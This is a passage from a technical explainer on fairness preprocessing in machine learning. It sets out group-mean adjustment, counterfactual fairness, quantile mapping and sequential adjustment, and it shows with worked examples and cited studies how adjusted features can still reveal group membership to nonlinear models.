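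We can always choose h so that h(U) has a mean of zero, by moving any constant into g. Since U is independent of S, the mean of h(U) is then zero within every group too, so E[A | S] = g(S). Substituting this into the adjustment gives

A′ = g(S) + h(U) − g(S) + E[A] = h(U) + E[A].

The sensitive attribute cancels, so A′ is a function of U alone. Since U is independent of S, A′ has the same full distribution in every group. If several features each satisfy the condition, the adjusted features are all functions of U, so even in combination they contain no information about S.

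Counterfactual fairness follows from the same calculation. If the same person belonged to group s′, the feature would be g(s′) + h(U), and the adjustment would subtract g(s′), again giving h(U) + E[A]. The downstream model would receive the same input, so its decision would have the same distribution. For example, the applicant who scored 70 in group 0 has an adjusted score of 80. In group 1, the applicant would have scored 90, which also adjusts to 80, so the predicted rating is 21 either way. Chen and colleagues prove counterfactual fairness for group-mean adjustment as part of their first theorem.

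The proof holds for any downstream model, whether linear or a neural network, and however biased the past decisions were. Counterfactual fairness does not guarantee good predictions, since, as Silva remarks, a coin flip is also counterfactually fair. Like the zero covariance, the cancellation is exact only with the true group means and approximate with estimated ones.

### How an interaction breaks the proof

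The cancellation fails if group membership changes how much the other causes matter. Suppose that members of group 1 get coaching that helps strong students and confuses weak ones, so that

A = 60 + 20·S + U + S·U.

With U equal to −10, 0 or 10, the scores are 50, 60 and 70 in group 0 and 60, 80 and 100 in group 1. The group means are still 60 and 80, so the adjustment adds 10 points in group 0 and subtracts 10 in group 1. What remains is

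A′ = 70 + (1 + S)·U,

which still contains S. An applicant with U = 10 has an adjusted score of 80 in group 0 but would have 90 in group 1. For an applicant with U = −10, the adjusted scores are 60 and 50. The covariance with S is zero, as always, but a university that admits everyone with an adjusted score above 85 takes a third of group 1 and nobody from group 0.

Sometimes a change of scale restores the condition. If everyone in group 1 earns 1.5 times what they would earn in group 0, the effect on income is not additive, since high earners gain more dollars. The effect on the logarithm of income is additive, so the analyst can adjust the logarithm instead. Taking logarithms does not help if group membership also changes the spread of log income, as it can in Chen and colleagues' simulated loans. A maximum score also breaks the condition, because someone who already has full marks cannot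 gain more.

### Testing past decisions

The same causal model can be used to test decisions people have already made. Chen and colleagues prove in their second theorem that, under the additive condition, past decisions are counterfactually fair if and only if they are independent of S given A′. For a lender, this means applicants with the same adjusted features must have the same approval rate in every group.

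Fixing a person's h(U) is the same as fixing A′. If this person belonged to group s, their feature would be g(s) + h(U), and their chance of approval would be the approval rate among actual members of group s with that feature. Those are exactly the members of group s with the same A′. Counterfactual fairness requires this rate to be the same for every s, which means that the decision is independent of group membership given A′.

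The theorem concerns yes-or-no decisions, but the same reasoning works for the interview ratings, which follow Y = 0.2·A + 10·S. Among applicants with an adjusted score of 60, the rating is 10 in group 0 and 24 in group 1. Of the 14-point gap, 10 points are the interviewers' bonus to group 1, and the other 4 come from the 20-point difference in test scores. Applicants with equal original scores would differ only by the bonus. If the interviewers dropped the bonus and gave everyone 0.2·A, they would treat equal original scores equally, but ratings would still differ by 4 points between groups at equal adjusted scores, so they would fail the fairness test. To pass, they would have to give group 0 a bonus of 4 points. An institution that thinks test scores should count at face value will not regard failing the fairness test in this way as discrimination.

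Chen and colleagues tried the test on two simulated lenders and a simulated admissions committee, repeating each setting 1,000 times. They used a conditional distance correlation test, which can detect nonlinear dependence, at the 5% significance level. When the decisions were fair, the test wrongly rejected fairness about 5% of the time, as it should. It detected unfair decisions more often as the degree of unfairness or the sample size increased.

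The fair simulations may have covered only easy cases, however. For the simpler lender, Chen and colleagues' condition for fairness is that race affects neither income nor approval directly. If all the fair simulations met that condition, they do not show whether the error rate stays at 5% when incomes differ between groups and the lender compensates exactly. The test is also impractical for large samples, so for about 200,000 real loan applications, Chen and colleagues instead fitted a logistic regression of the decision on S and the preprocessed features and tested the coefficient of S. This also assumes that the logistic form is correct.

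If the additive condition is false, the test can flag fair decisions as discriminatory. In the coaching example, let U also take values between −10 and 10, and let a university admit everyone whose U is above 8. This rule is counterfactually fair because U does not depend on the group. But an adjusted score of 80 corresponds to U = 10 in group 0 and U = 5 in group 1. Among people with that score, the university accepts those in group 0 and rejects those in group 1, so with a large enough sample, the test would indicate discrimination.

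### What data cannot settle

An analyst can partly check the additive condition. If it holds, each feature's distribution has the same shape in every group and differs only in location. The condition is therefore false if one group's scores are more spread out than another's, but it may still be false even when the shapes match.

Imagine that the six scores follow

A = 60 + 20·S + (1 − 2·S)·U,

so that whatever helps a person in group 0 would hurt them equally in group 1. Because the values of U are symmetric around zero, both groups have exactly the same scores as under the additive model. But the applicant who scored 70 in group 0 would now have scored 70 in group 1 as well, instead of 90. The adjusted score would be 80 in group 0 and 60 in group 1, with predicted ratings of 21 and 17. The data and the adjustment are unchanged, yet the predictions are no longer counterfactually fair.

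De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, constructs the same kind of pair of models for a medical trial. In one model, a patient who does better than average at one dose would be equally far above average at a higher dose, while in the other the patient would be equally far below it. Even a perfectly randomised trial cannot distinguish the two models, because it shows the distribution of outcomes at each dose but never the same patient's outcome at both. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) proves a general result of this kind, that the measures behind counterfactual fairness can never be computed from observational data and a causal diagram, even if the unrecorded causes are independent.

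Infinitely many models lie between the two extremes. Silva describes them with the correlation ρ between the score a person would get in group 0 and the score the same person would get in group 1. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, the additive condition corresponds to ρ = 1 and the reversed model to ρ = −1. With ρ = 0.5, someone who scores two standard deviations above the mean of their own group would, on average, score one standard deviation above the mean of the other. We cannot determine ρ from data because we never observe both scores for the same person. The reversed model is far-fetched, but ρ = 1 is also hard to believe, since a disadvantage rarely affects everyone by the same amount.

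When Kusner and colleagues introduced counterfactual fairness in 2017, they acknowledged that structural equations are generally unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable, and wrote that modellers should treat them as provisional conjectures.

Chen and colleagues accept that data often cannot identify the model. But because nobody observes U, they argue, the analyst can redefine it as a person's rank within their own group, on a scale from 0 to 1. The function f_A then converts the rank back into a feature value, so a higher rank means a higher value in every group. Under this definition, quantile mapping, a related method that matches people by rank instead of subtracting means, produces counterfactually fair decisions. This works for most kinds of features, but not for those that mix continuous and discrete values, such as a test on which many people get full marks.

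This reply does little for group-mean adjustment, because the rank model is additive only if the groups' distributions have the same shape. It also changes what the conclusion means. Relabelling U is harmless if the same relabelling applies to every group. In the reversed model, though, a person's rank rises with U in group 0 and falls with U in group 1, so replacing U with the rank changes the score that each person would have had in the other group. The claim that an applicant would have kept the same rank becomes the analyst's convention, and counterfactual fairness is guaranteed only under that convention. Silva similarly argues that such ranks are mathematical constructs, and that the analyst has no grounds for treating them as the real unrecorded causes.

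The convention may still be reasonable. De Lara argues that analysts should choose their counterfactual assumptions openly and keep them separate from the parts of the model that data can test. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, write that additivity may be restrictive in practice. They assume only that each feature strictly increases with a single unrecorded cause in every group. This assumption allows interactions like the one in the coaching example, but it requires every person to keep their rank. It therefore excludes the reversal and, for normally distributed scores, every ρ below 1.

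### The dispute over demographic parity

If the causal model is partly a matter of choice, counterfactual fairness may add little to demographic parity. To prove that the two are nearly equivalent, Rosenblatt and R. Teal Witter start with any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and define the person's unrecorded cause, U, as its prediction. Because of parity, U has the same distribution in every group. The predictor returns U, so changing a person's group doesn't change the prediction, and the predictor is counterfactually fair.

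By this argument, even a lender who approves the higher-earning half of white applicants and the lower-earning half of Black applicants would count as counterfactually fair. In the proof, the underlying trait is simply being approved by this lender. The best-paid Black applicant lacks that trait, so if white, that applicant would have been among the lower-earning white applicants.

Silva objects that the proof treats a mathematical construct as a cause. A causal model has to come from knowledge of the subject, and for any predictor that satisfies parity, an adversary can pick a model that fits the data and under which the predictor is unfair. The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than their titles suggest, since Rosenblatt and Witter say that they consider a setting where they can build a causal model of their choice, and they cite earlier work showing that parity does not guarantee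 counterfactual fairness when the model is fixed in advance. Their equivalence therefore depends on choosing the model after the predictor, to suit it. Under that condition, counterfactual fairness would protect nobody whom parity does not already protect, which is a good reason to side with Silva.

The opposite implication, from counterfactual fairness to demographic parity, is less controversial. It holds if U is independent of S and the predictor uses only U. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves this for a model of university admissions without confounding (hidden common causes), and notes that a valid test of parity is then also a valid test of counterfactual fairness. Silva notes that the implication does not hold in general, for instance when a predictor also uses variables that come before the sensitive attribute in the causal order.

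Rosenblatt and Witter applied this kind of check to the law school residuals. They compared the ranks of the residuals across four groups of students, divided by race and sex. Under the additive model, the residuals should have the same distribution in all four groups. If they did, the probability of a difference as large as the one found would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the entrance exam and 0.013 for earlier grades. Predictions trained on the residuals also differed between the groups. The model gives race and sex separate effects with no interaction, so some of the difference may be in the groups' means rather than the shapes of their distributions. Either way, the additive model does not fit the exam scores. Silva responds that calling such predictions counterfactually fair is meaningless if the causal model is wrong.

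## What the adjustment leaves behind

When the sensitive attribute is categorical, group-mean adjustment removes its entire effect on a feature's average. When the attribute is continuous, such as age, adjusting with a straight-line regression can leave some of the effect in place if the average follows a curve.

Two groups have the same distribution only if every function of the features has the same average in both. The adjustment guarantees equal averages for the features and their weighted sums, but not for squares or products of two features, and it does not guarantee equal shares of people above a cutoff. Approval rules and nonlinear models depend on such quantities. With some kinds of data, the adjustment even makes group membership easier to recover than it was from the original features.

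### Spread and shape

Adjusted test scores could be normally distributed with a mean of 70 in both groups but a standard deviation of 5 in group 0 and 15 in group 1. A cutoff of 85 is then three standard deviations above the mean in group 0 and one in group 1, so about 0.1% of group 0 and 16% of group 1 pass. At a cutoff of 55, the pass rates are 99.9% and 84%. A selective institution therefore favours the group with more varied scores, and a lenient one favours the other.

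The adjustment can even widen the gap in pass rates. If the groups are of equal size and originally averaged 75 and 65, then 2.3% of group 0 and 9.1% of group 1 scored above 85, a gap of about 7 percentage points. The adjustment lowers every score in group 0, which already had few very high scores, by 5 and raises every score in group 1 by 5, so the gap grows to 16 percentage points.

These scores linearly guard group membership because the group means are equal. But if the groups are the same size, guessing group 1 for every score more than 7.9 points from 70, and group 0 for the rest, will be right about 74% of the time.

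Groups can also differ when their means and standard deviations match. If 50% of group 0 scores 60 and 50% scores 80, while 80% of group 1 scores 65 and 20% scores 90, both groups have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. At a cutoff of 75, 50% of group 0 and 20% of group 1 pass. At a cutoff of 85, nobody in group 0 passes, but 20% of group 1 still does.

A logistic model can turn differences in spread into unequal average probabilities even without a cutoff. Suppose the model gives everyone in group 0 log-odds of 2, and gives half of group 1 log-odds of 0 and the other half 4, so that both groups average 2. The average probability is 88% in group 0 but 74% in group 1, because log-odds of 0 and 4 correspond to probabilities of 50% and 98%. The S-shaped curve that converts log-odds to probability flattens near 100%, so going from 2 to 4 raises the probability less than going from 2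 to 0 lowers it. When approval is rare, the curve bends the other way. If the average log-odds are −2 and the spreads are unchanged, the average probability is 12% in group 0 and 26% in group 1.

### Simulated incomes and capped test scores

Chen and colleagues used their simulated bank to examine differences in spread. Income in the simulation is log-normal, meaning its logarithm is normally distributed. They kept the standard deviation of log income at 0.2 in the poorer group and raised it in steps from 0.2 to 0.56 in the richer group.

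If the poorer group's median income is $50,000, the richer group's is about $82,000. An applicant who earns more than 84% of the poorer group is about $10,000 above that group's mean. An applicant with the same rank in the richer group is about $17,000 above its mean if the two standard deviations are equal, and about $48,000 above it if the richer group's is 2.8 times as large. The adjustment preserves these distances, so applicants with the same rank in different groups would have different adjusted incomes, even in the mildest version of the simulation.

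Chen and colleagues measured unfairness as the average change in the predicted chance of approval when each applicant moves to the other group and keeps their rank. Wang and colleagues' algorithm, which uses the same group-mean shift, did not bring this change to zero, but quantile mapping did. The methods did not differ significantly in accuracy. Quantile mapping has an advantage on this measure because the measure uses quantile mapping to work out what each applicant would have earned in the other group. That is legitimate in this simulation because the equation for income preserves each person's rank.

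Another of their simulations, copied from Wang and colleagues, models an admissions test with a maximum score. Women's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Men's scores come from the same distribution plus a bonus, with the total capped at 1. Chen and colleagues raised the bonus from 0 to 0.8.

With a bonus of 0.5, half of the men get full marks. The average score is 0.875 for men and 0.5 for women, so if there are equal numbers of men and women, the adjustment subtracts about 0.19 from every man's score and adds it to every woman's. The men with full marks then have an adjusted score of 0.81, the highest any man can have. But 37.5% of the women, or almost 19% of all applicants, are above 0.81. A university that admitted only the top sixth by adjusted score would therefore admit no men.

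The ceiling also explains the impossible score of 1.48 that Chen and colleagues criticised, because a woman who scored 0.98 could have scored at most 0.02 higher as a man.

No method made the decisions counterfactually fair in this simulation. Quantile mapping came closest, but it cannot separate the men with full marks who would have scored highest on a harder test from the rest. Wang and colleagues had reported perfect fairness for their algorithm on the same example. Their fairness measure estimates the score each applicant would have had in the other group by applying the same group-mean shift as the algorithm, so it could not detect the remaining unfairness.

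### Features that vary together

Even if each feature has the same distribution in every group, a combination of features can reveal the group. For example, suppose an employer uses two tests. On each test, both groups have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the adjustment changes nothing. In group 0 the two scores have a correlation of 0.8, so people who do well on one test usually do well on the other. In group 1 the correlation is −0.8.

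Neither test alone carries any information about group membership. But the product of the two scores is positive when an applicant is above average on both tests or below average on both, which is true of 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1. If the groups are the same size, guessing the group from the sign of the product is right 80% of the time.

An employer who hires everyone with above-average scores on both tests would hire 40% of group 0 and 10% of group 1. Adding the scores instead does not avoid the problem. The sum has a variance of 2 + 2ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so its standard deviation is 1.9 in group 0 and 0.6 in group 1. As a result, 15% of group 0 and 0.1% of group 1 have a total above 2.

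Few real pairs of features will have such strong and opposite correlations. But fifty features form 1,225 pairs, and a flexible model can combine many small differences across those pairs.

### Yes/no features

The differences between groups described so far were already in the data, but with yes/no features the adjustment itself creates a new one. Suppose two groups of equal size, where 30% of group 0 and 60% of group 1 own a home, recorded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The overall mean is 0.45, so the adjustment adds 0.15 to each value in group 0 and subtracts 0.15 from each value in group 1.

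| Group | Share of homeowners | "No" becomes | "Yes" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.15 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 60% | −0.15 | 0.85 |

Before the adjustment, the best guess is that homeowners belong to group 1 and everyone else to group 0. This guess is right for 60% of group 1 and 70% of group 0, or 65% overall. Afterwards, each of the four values occurs in only one group, so a model that learns which values belong to which group is right every time.

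The covariance with group membership is still zero. The values −0.15, 0.15, 0.85 and 1.15 belong to groups 1, 0, 1 and 0, respectively. A linear predictor can only rise or fall along this sequence, so it cannot follow the alternation between groups. A decision tree splits the data at a series of cutoffs and can separate the groups with three of them.

The leak is just as large when the groups differ only slightly. If 50% of one group and 51% of the other owned homes, guessing the group from the original feature would be only 50.5% accurate. The adjustment would shift each group's values by just 0.005, in opposite directions, but a tree could then separate the groups perfectly. The leak disappears only when the rates are exactly equal, because then the adjustment does nothing.

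Any feature with whole-number values, such as age in years or number of earlier convictions, carries the same risk. The six applicants' test scores were unaffected only because the shifts were exactly 10 points. With shifts of +10.3 and −9.8, every adjusted score would end in .3 in group 0 and .2 in group 1. Rounding the adjusted values to whole numbers doesn't solve the problem for homeownership, because it restores the original zeros and ones.

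### How a shift adds information

A calculation that uses only the features cannot increase the information they contain about group membership (the data processing inequality from information theory). This limit does not apply to group-mean adjustment, because it also uses S. It subtracts a different number in each group, so anyone who can detect which number it subtracted knows the group.

This can happen with continuous features too. Suppose everyone in group 0 scores close to 50, while half of group 1 scores close to 50 and half close to 90. If the groups are of equal size, the best guess of a person's group from the original scores is right 75% of the time, because the low scorers in group 1 look like members of group 0. The group means are 50 and 70, and the overall mean is 60. The adjustment moves group 0 up to 60 and group 1 down to 40 and 80. The groups no longer overlap, and a model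 with two cutoffs can separate them without error.

EleutherAI warns against training deep neural networks on data edited with oracle LEACE, which is the same operation as group-mean adjustment when the attribute is categorical. In its preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on the edited data were often better at extracting the concept the edit was meant to remove than networks trained on the original data. It published no figures for these experiments. It suspects that the method is safer inside an already trained network, which cannot adapt to the traces the edit leaves. Ordinary LEACE does not use the label of the case it edits, so it cannot add information about that label.

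A downstream model will use group membership if this improves its predictions, even though it isn't trained to predict anyone's group. If the university in the interview example also recorded homeownership, a decision tree trained on the adjusted features could identify each applicant's group from the adjusted homeownership column alone and restore the full ten-point bonus that interviewers gave group 1.

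### Tests with nonlinear models

Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, showed how large this effect can be. They studied the use of regression to remove nuisance variables from medical data, which amounts to subtracting group means when the variable has two values. In their main experiments, they used the outcome itself as the nuisance variable, removing it from the features and then training models to predict it from what was left. This is an extreme case for medicine, but it directly tests the fairness question of whether a model can recover S from features adjusted for S.

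On ten public datasets, removing group means made logistic regression worse at predicting group membership, as intended, but often made nonlinear models better at it. Decision trees improved on eight of the ten, random forests and neural networks on seven each, and support vector machines with a nonlinear kernel on five.

One of the datasets records whether a bank's customers signed up for a term deposit. Hamdan and colleagues measured performance with the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. A decision tree with only two levels scored 0.75 on the original features and 0.98 on the adjusted ones, although the median correlation between a feature's original and adjusted versions was 0.99.

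To check where the improvement came from, they randomly shuffled each feature among the customers before removing the group means. The tree scored 0.48 on the shuffled features before the removal and 0.99 after it. Because shuffling had destroyed any real connection with the outcome, the information must have come from the removal step. Shuffling leaves small accidental differences between the group means, so removing them shifts each group by a slightly different amount, which is enough to identify the groups.

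Their test with two yes/no features from heart patients shows the same mechanism as the homeownership example. Before the removal, the decision tree had 117 nodes and an AUROC of 0.74; afterwards it had five nodes and an AUROC of 0.99. In a simulation with a yes/no feature that was perfectly balanced between the groups, nothing leaked. After they swapped just two values, the removal raised the AUROC from 0.52 to 1.00.

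Leaks from continuous features were weaker but added up. Hamdan and colleagues simulated skewed features whose distribution differed somewhat between two groups, and an outcome that depended only on group and chance. With one feature, a random forest did worse than a constant guess both before and after the removal. With 100 features, the share of the outcome's variation that it explained rose from about zero to 18%.

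Nuisance variables other than the outcome can leak too. Hamdan and colleagues tried to diagnose attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from speech recordings without relying on age, sex, education or depression. Removing these four variables raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86. Most of the increase came from the depression score, which is strongly related to the diagnosis in these data. When the depression score was the only variable removed, even shuffled speech features gave an AUROC of 0.84. A clinic that trusted the improvement would be using an ADHD test that partly detects depression.

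*Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* (2025) describes a milder case. Its models predicted scores on a cognitive test better after the removal of sex, age and education, which should have made prediction harder. The paper infers that the removal step leaked information about these variables, although the difference was small.

*Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji, 2025) provides the clearest test on data about people's jobs, income and credit. A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained on many tables that uses rows of a new dataset as examples and predicts further rows without more training. Kenfack and colleagues applied Fairlearn's CorrelationRemover at full strength to eight datasets, each with one binary sensitive attribute, and used such models to predict that attribute from the other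 columns.

With the original features, the model TabPFN correctly predicted group membership for 64% to 91% of people, depending on the dataset. With the adjusted features, it was right for 100% of people in all eight datasets. A second model, TabICL, did equally well except for one result of 99.9%. Many of the census features, such as age and weekly working hours, are whole numbers, so the fractions that the adjustment adds probably revealed each person's group.

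Kenfack and colleagues also measured the effect on TabPFN's predictions. The parity gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between the two groups' rates of positive predictions.

| Prediction | Sensitive attribute | Correct guesses of S from original features | Parity gap, original features | Parity gap, adjusted features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Gender | 77% | 14.2 | 26.8 |
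| Employment | Gender | 64% | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| Long commute | Gender | 76% | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Same address as a year ago | Gender | 68% | 2.3 | 6.3 |
| Public health insurance | Gender | 91% | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Credit risk | Age | 73% | 5.1 | 11.8 |
| Diabetes | Race | 80% | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Attractiveness of a face | Gender | 85% | 14.5 | 13.2 |

The gap grew clearly in four datasets and stayed about the same or shrank slightly in the other four, even though the attribute was fully recoverable in all eight. A model that can recover gender will rely on it only if gender helps predict the outcome once the other features are known. Gender evidently helped predict income, since the model's accuracy rose from 80.8% to 81.4% as its predictions became less fair.

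Kenfack and colleagues recommend adjusting only the training data and leaving new cases unchanged. When they did this, TabPFN's accuracy at predicting gender in the income data fell to 54%, and its income predictions became fairer than with no adjustment. But the new cases still contain information about gender. They keep their original features, from which the same model predicted gender with 77% accuracy when its training examples were also unadjusted. Its accuracy drops because the adjusted examples no longer match the new cases. This variant also loses the guarantee that linear models will give each group the same average prediction, because that guarantee depends on shifting the new cases too.

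The problem also occurs outside foundation models. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) trained XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, on the Alabama part of the same income data. With gender as the sensitive attribute, its predictions were much less fair with features processed by the CorrelationRemover than with the original features.

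### People with the same outcome

Group membership can also become easier to detect among people with the same outcome, such as borrowers who all repaid their loans. He and colleagues studied this with 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. In their scenario, the hospital shares embeddings of the X-rays so that others can learn to detect a collapsed lung, but it wants to hide whether the patient had a chest tube, because this reveals past treatment. Doctors treat collapsed lungs with chest tubes, and a collapsed lung is visible on 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without one.

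He and colleagues computed the embeddings with three different image models. For each model, they trained attackers on the edited embeddings and tube status of some patients, then tested the attackers on other patients. The attackers also received the diagnosis. To measure what the embeddings revealed beyond it, He and colleagues calculated the AUROC only from comparisons between images with the same diagnosis.

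One of the edits He and colleagues tested, post-hoc orthogonalization, subtracts the difference between the group means, as group-mean adjustment does. It helped the attackers, raising a small neural network's AUROC from 0.88 to 0.94 with the first image model, 0.81 to 0.88 with the second and 0.80 to 0.95 with the third. They added this analysis after their main experiment, so it is exploratory, but the increase is well beyond what chance would explain for all three models.

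He and colleagues attribute the increase to the link between tubes and the diagnosis. Rounding does not explain it, because embeddings are not whole numbers. For example, a feature that is 1 if the lung has collapsed and 0 otherwise contains no information about tubes beyond the diagnosis. Its mean is 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for the others, so the adjustment lowers its value by 0.77 for images with a tube relative to the rest. Among images of collapsed lungs, those with a tube now have a value 0.77 lower than those without. An attacker who knows the diagnosis can therefore tell from the feature whether the patient has a tube.

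The same thing happens in lending. Let Y be 1 for borrowers who repay and 0 for the others, and suppose that the average of a feature is

m + d·Y + g·S,

where d is the difference between people with different outcomes and g is the difference between groups among people with the same outcome. If β is the repayment rate in group 1 minus the rate in group 0, the group means differ by g + β·d. The adjustment subtracts all of this, so among people with the same outcome the difference becomes

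g − (g + β·d) = −β·d.

The remaining difference does not depend on the original difference g. If 90% of group 1 and 70% of group 0 repay, and borrowers who repay earn $20,000 more than those who default, then β·d is $4,000. Among borrowers who repay, the average adjusted income is $4,000 lower in group 1 than in group 0. A lender who approves applicants with high adjusted incomes will tend to reject a larger share of the borrowers who would repay in group 1 than in group 0.

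Even a linear model can detect this difference. He and colleagues prove that no edit that equalises the group means can avoid the conflict. If the groups have different outcome rates and the edited features still differ on average between outcomes, then for at least one outcome, S must be linearly associated with the features among people with that outcome.

He and colleagues compared linear and nonlinear attackers on embeddings edited with ordinary LEACE. With their main image model, the edit lowered the AUROC among images with the same diagnosis from 0.82 to 0.61 for a logistic regression, but only from 0.88 to 0.77 for the neural network. Part of the signal left for the logistic regression came from estimation error in the edit. When they fitted LEACE on the same embeddings that the hospital would release, the logistic regression's AUROC was still 0.56 among images without a collapsed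 lung and 0.53 among those with one. They attribute these smaller remainders to the conflict itself.

The contrast was sharper in photographs of celebrities, where He and colleagues tested 85 pairs of facial attributes with four image models. After LEACE, linear attackers who saw only the embeddings reached an average AUROC of 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the image model, while neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. Because LEACE cannot add information, everything the attackers recovered must have been in the embeddings before the edit.

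An audit of the whole population can miss treatment information that remains in the embeddings. On the X-rays, an attacker who saw only the LEACE-edited embeddings detected tubes with an AUROC of 0.80, while someone who knew only the diagnosis would reach 0.89. An auditor who compared the two would conclude that the embeddings reveal nothing about treatment beyond the diagnosis, but the comparison within each diagnosis shows that they do.

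Making the features fully independent of S would not remove this conflict. He et al. prove that when outcome rates differ between groups, any score computed from such features that helps predict the outcome must depend on S among people with the same outcome. This is a known incompatibility between demographic parity and the requirement that predictions be independent of group membership among people with the same outcome.

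## Methods that equalise more or work without labels

Quantile mapping, sequential adjustment and optimal transport equalise more of the features' distribution than group-mean adjustment does, but they need more data. Like group-mean adjustment, LEACE equalises only averages, but it can edit a new person's features without knowing their group.

### Quantile mapping

Quantile mapping gives people with the same rank in different groups the same value. It needs each person's group and the full distribution of every feature in every group. Let Fₛ(a) be the share of group s with a value of at most a, and let Fₛ⁻¹ turn such a rank back into a value. For a person in group r, Chen and colleagues replace the value a with

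Σₛ P(S = s) · Fₛ⁻¹(Fᵣ(a)).

The procedure finds a person's rank in their own group, looks up the value at that rank in every group, and averages these values, weighting each by its group's share of the population.

In the coaching example, with groups of equal size, group-mean adjustment and quantile mapping give these results:

| Rank in group | Original, group 0 | Original, group 1 | Group-mean adjustment, group 0 | Group-mean adjustment, group 1 | Quantile mapping, both groups |
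|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 50 | 60 | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| Middle | 60 | 80 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Highest | 70 | 100 | 80 | 90 | 85 |

For any continuous feature, ranks within each group are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the mapped values have the same distribution in every group.

If the scores are normally distributed, the formula shifts and rescales them. Take two equally large groups with a mean of 70 and standard deviations of 5 and 15. After the mapping, both have a standard deviation of 10, and 6.7% of each group scores above 85. With group-mean adjustment, the pass rates are 0.1% and 16%. The mapping equalises the pass rates by giving the groups different cutoffs on the original test, 77.5 for group 0 and 92.5 for group 1.

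Chen and colleagues prove that decisions based on the mapped features are counterfactually fair under a weaker condition than additivity. The derivative of the feature with respect to the unrecorded cause U may differ in size between groups but must have the same sign, so a change in U that raises the feature in one group raises it in every group. The coaching example meets this condition, with derivatives of 1 and 2, but the reversed model, with derivatives of 1 and −1, does not.

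To see why the condition is enough, suppose the feature rises with U in every group. A person's rank is then the share of people in their group with a lower U. Since U is independent of S, the person would have the same rank, and so the same mapped value, in any group.

This argument works only if each feature has a single unrecorded cause. Suppose a score is talent plus luck in group 0, but talent plus three times luck in group 1. Both causes raise the score in both groups. But someone with a talent of 2 and no luck scores 2 in either group, while someone with no talent and a luck of 1 scores 1 in group 0 and 3 in group 1. The first person ranks above the second in group 0 and below them in group 1, so at least one of their ranks must differ between the groups.

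Quantile mapping also needs more data than group-mean adjustment. In a group of 50 people, the value at the 98th percentile depends on one or two of them, while the mean depends on all 50.

It does not work properly for yes/no features either, although Chen and colleagues count discrete features among those it can handle. In the earlier example of two equally large groups, 30% of group 0 and 60% of group 1 own homes. Homeowners have the top rank in both groups, so they keep the value 1. Non-owners in group 0 have a rank of 0.7, which corresponds to "no" in their own group but "yes" in group 1, so they get the average, ½. Non-owners in group 1 get 0. A model can therefore identify every non-owner's group, and the group averages also differ slightly, at 0.65 for group 0 and 0.60 for group 1.

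### Repair to a median distribution

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2015) had already proposed a similar repair in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*. They also find each person's rank within their group, but then assign the median of the groups' values at that rank rather than the weighted average.

They illustrate the repair with invented scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test. Women have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, and men have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. The repaired scores have a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A man with 500 and a woman with 750 are both two standard deviations above their group's mean, so both get 625. Group-mean adjustment would give the man 575 and the woman 675 if there were equal numbers of men and women.

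The repair gives the same result as quantile mapping when there are two groups of equal size, but the results can differ a lot with more groups. Suppose the values at some rank are 50, 60 and 100 in three groups. The repair uses the median, which is 60 whatever the groups' sizes. Quantile mapping uses the weighted average, which is 56 if the first group makes up 80% of the population and the others 10% each, but 91 if the third group makes up 80%. The median minimises the total distance between the common distribution and the groups, counting each group once, while the weighted average minimises the mean squared change per person.

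The repair handles only features with a natural order, so Feldman and colleagues first drop unordered categorical features. Their implementation also divides every group into as many rank bands as the smallest group has members. If that group has 30 people, each repaired feature can take at most 30 different values.

The loss of accuracy varied widely between datasets. Feldman and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct predictions for each outcome, averaged over the outcomes. On census data about income, a full repair for gender reduced it from about 74% to 72%. On 1,000 German credit records, a full repair for age reduced it from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

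### Adjusting features in sequence

Both methods adjust each feature separately, so they don't change the rank correlations between features within each group. In the earlier example of two tests, with a correlation of 0.8 in group 0 and −0.8 in group 1, quantile mapping would change nothing. An employer who required above-average scores on both tests would still hire 40% of group 0 and 10% of group 1.

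Johndrow and Lum solve this by adjusting the features in sequence:

1. Replace the first feature with the value at the same rank in the whole population.
2. For the second feature, find the person's rank among people with the same S and the same adjusted first feature. Replace it with the value at that rank in the whole population.
3. Continue through the remaining features, each time comparing the person with people who have the same S and the same values of all the features already adjusted.

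Each adjusted feature is independent of S and of the adjusted features before it. Writing X̃₁ and X̃₂ for the first two, the joint distribution within group s is

p(x̃₁, x̃₂ | s) = p(x̃₁ | s) · p(x̃₂ | x̃₁, s) = p(x̃₁) · p(x̃₂),

which does not depend on s. No combination of the adjusted features therefore carries information about the group.

In the example, the first test stays as it is. In group 0, people's average score on the second test is 0.8 times their first score, with a standard deviation of 0.6 around that average. The adjusted second score is therefore (X₂ − 0.8·X₁)/0.6 in group 0 and (X₂ + 0.8·X₁)/0.6 in group 1. The employer now hires 25% of each group.

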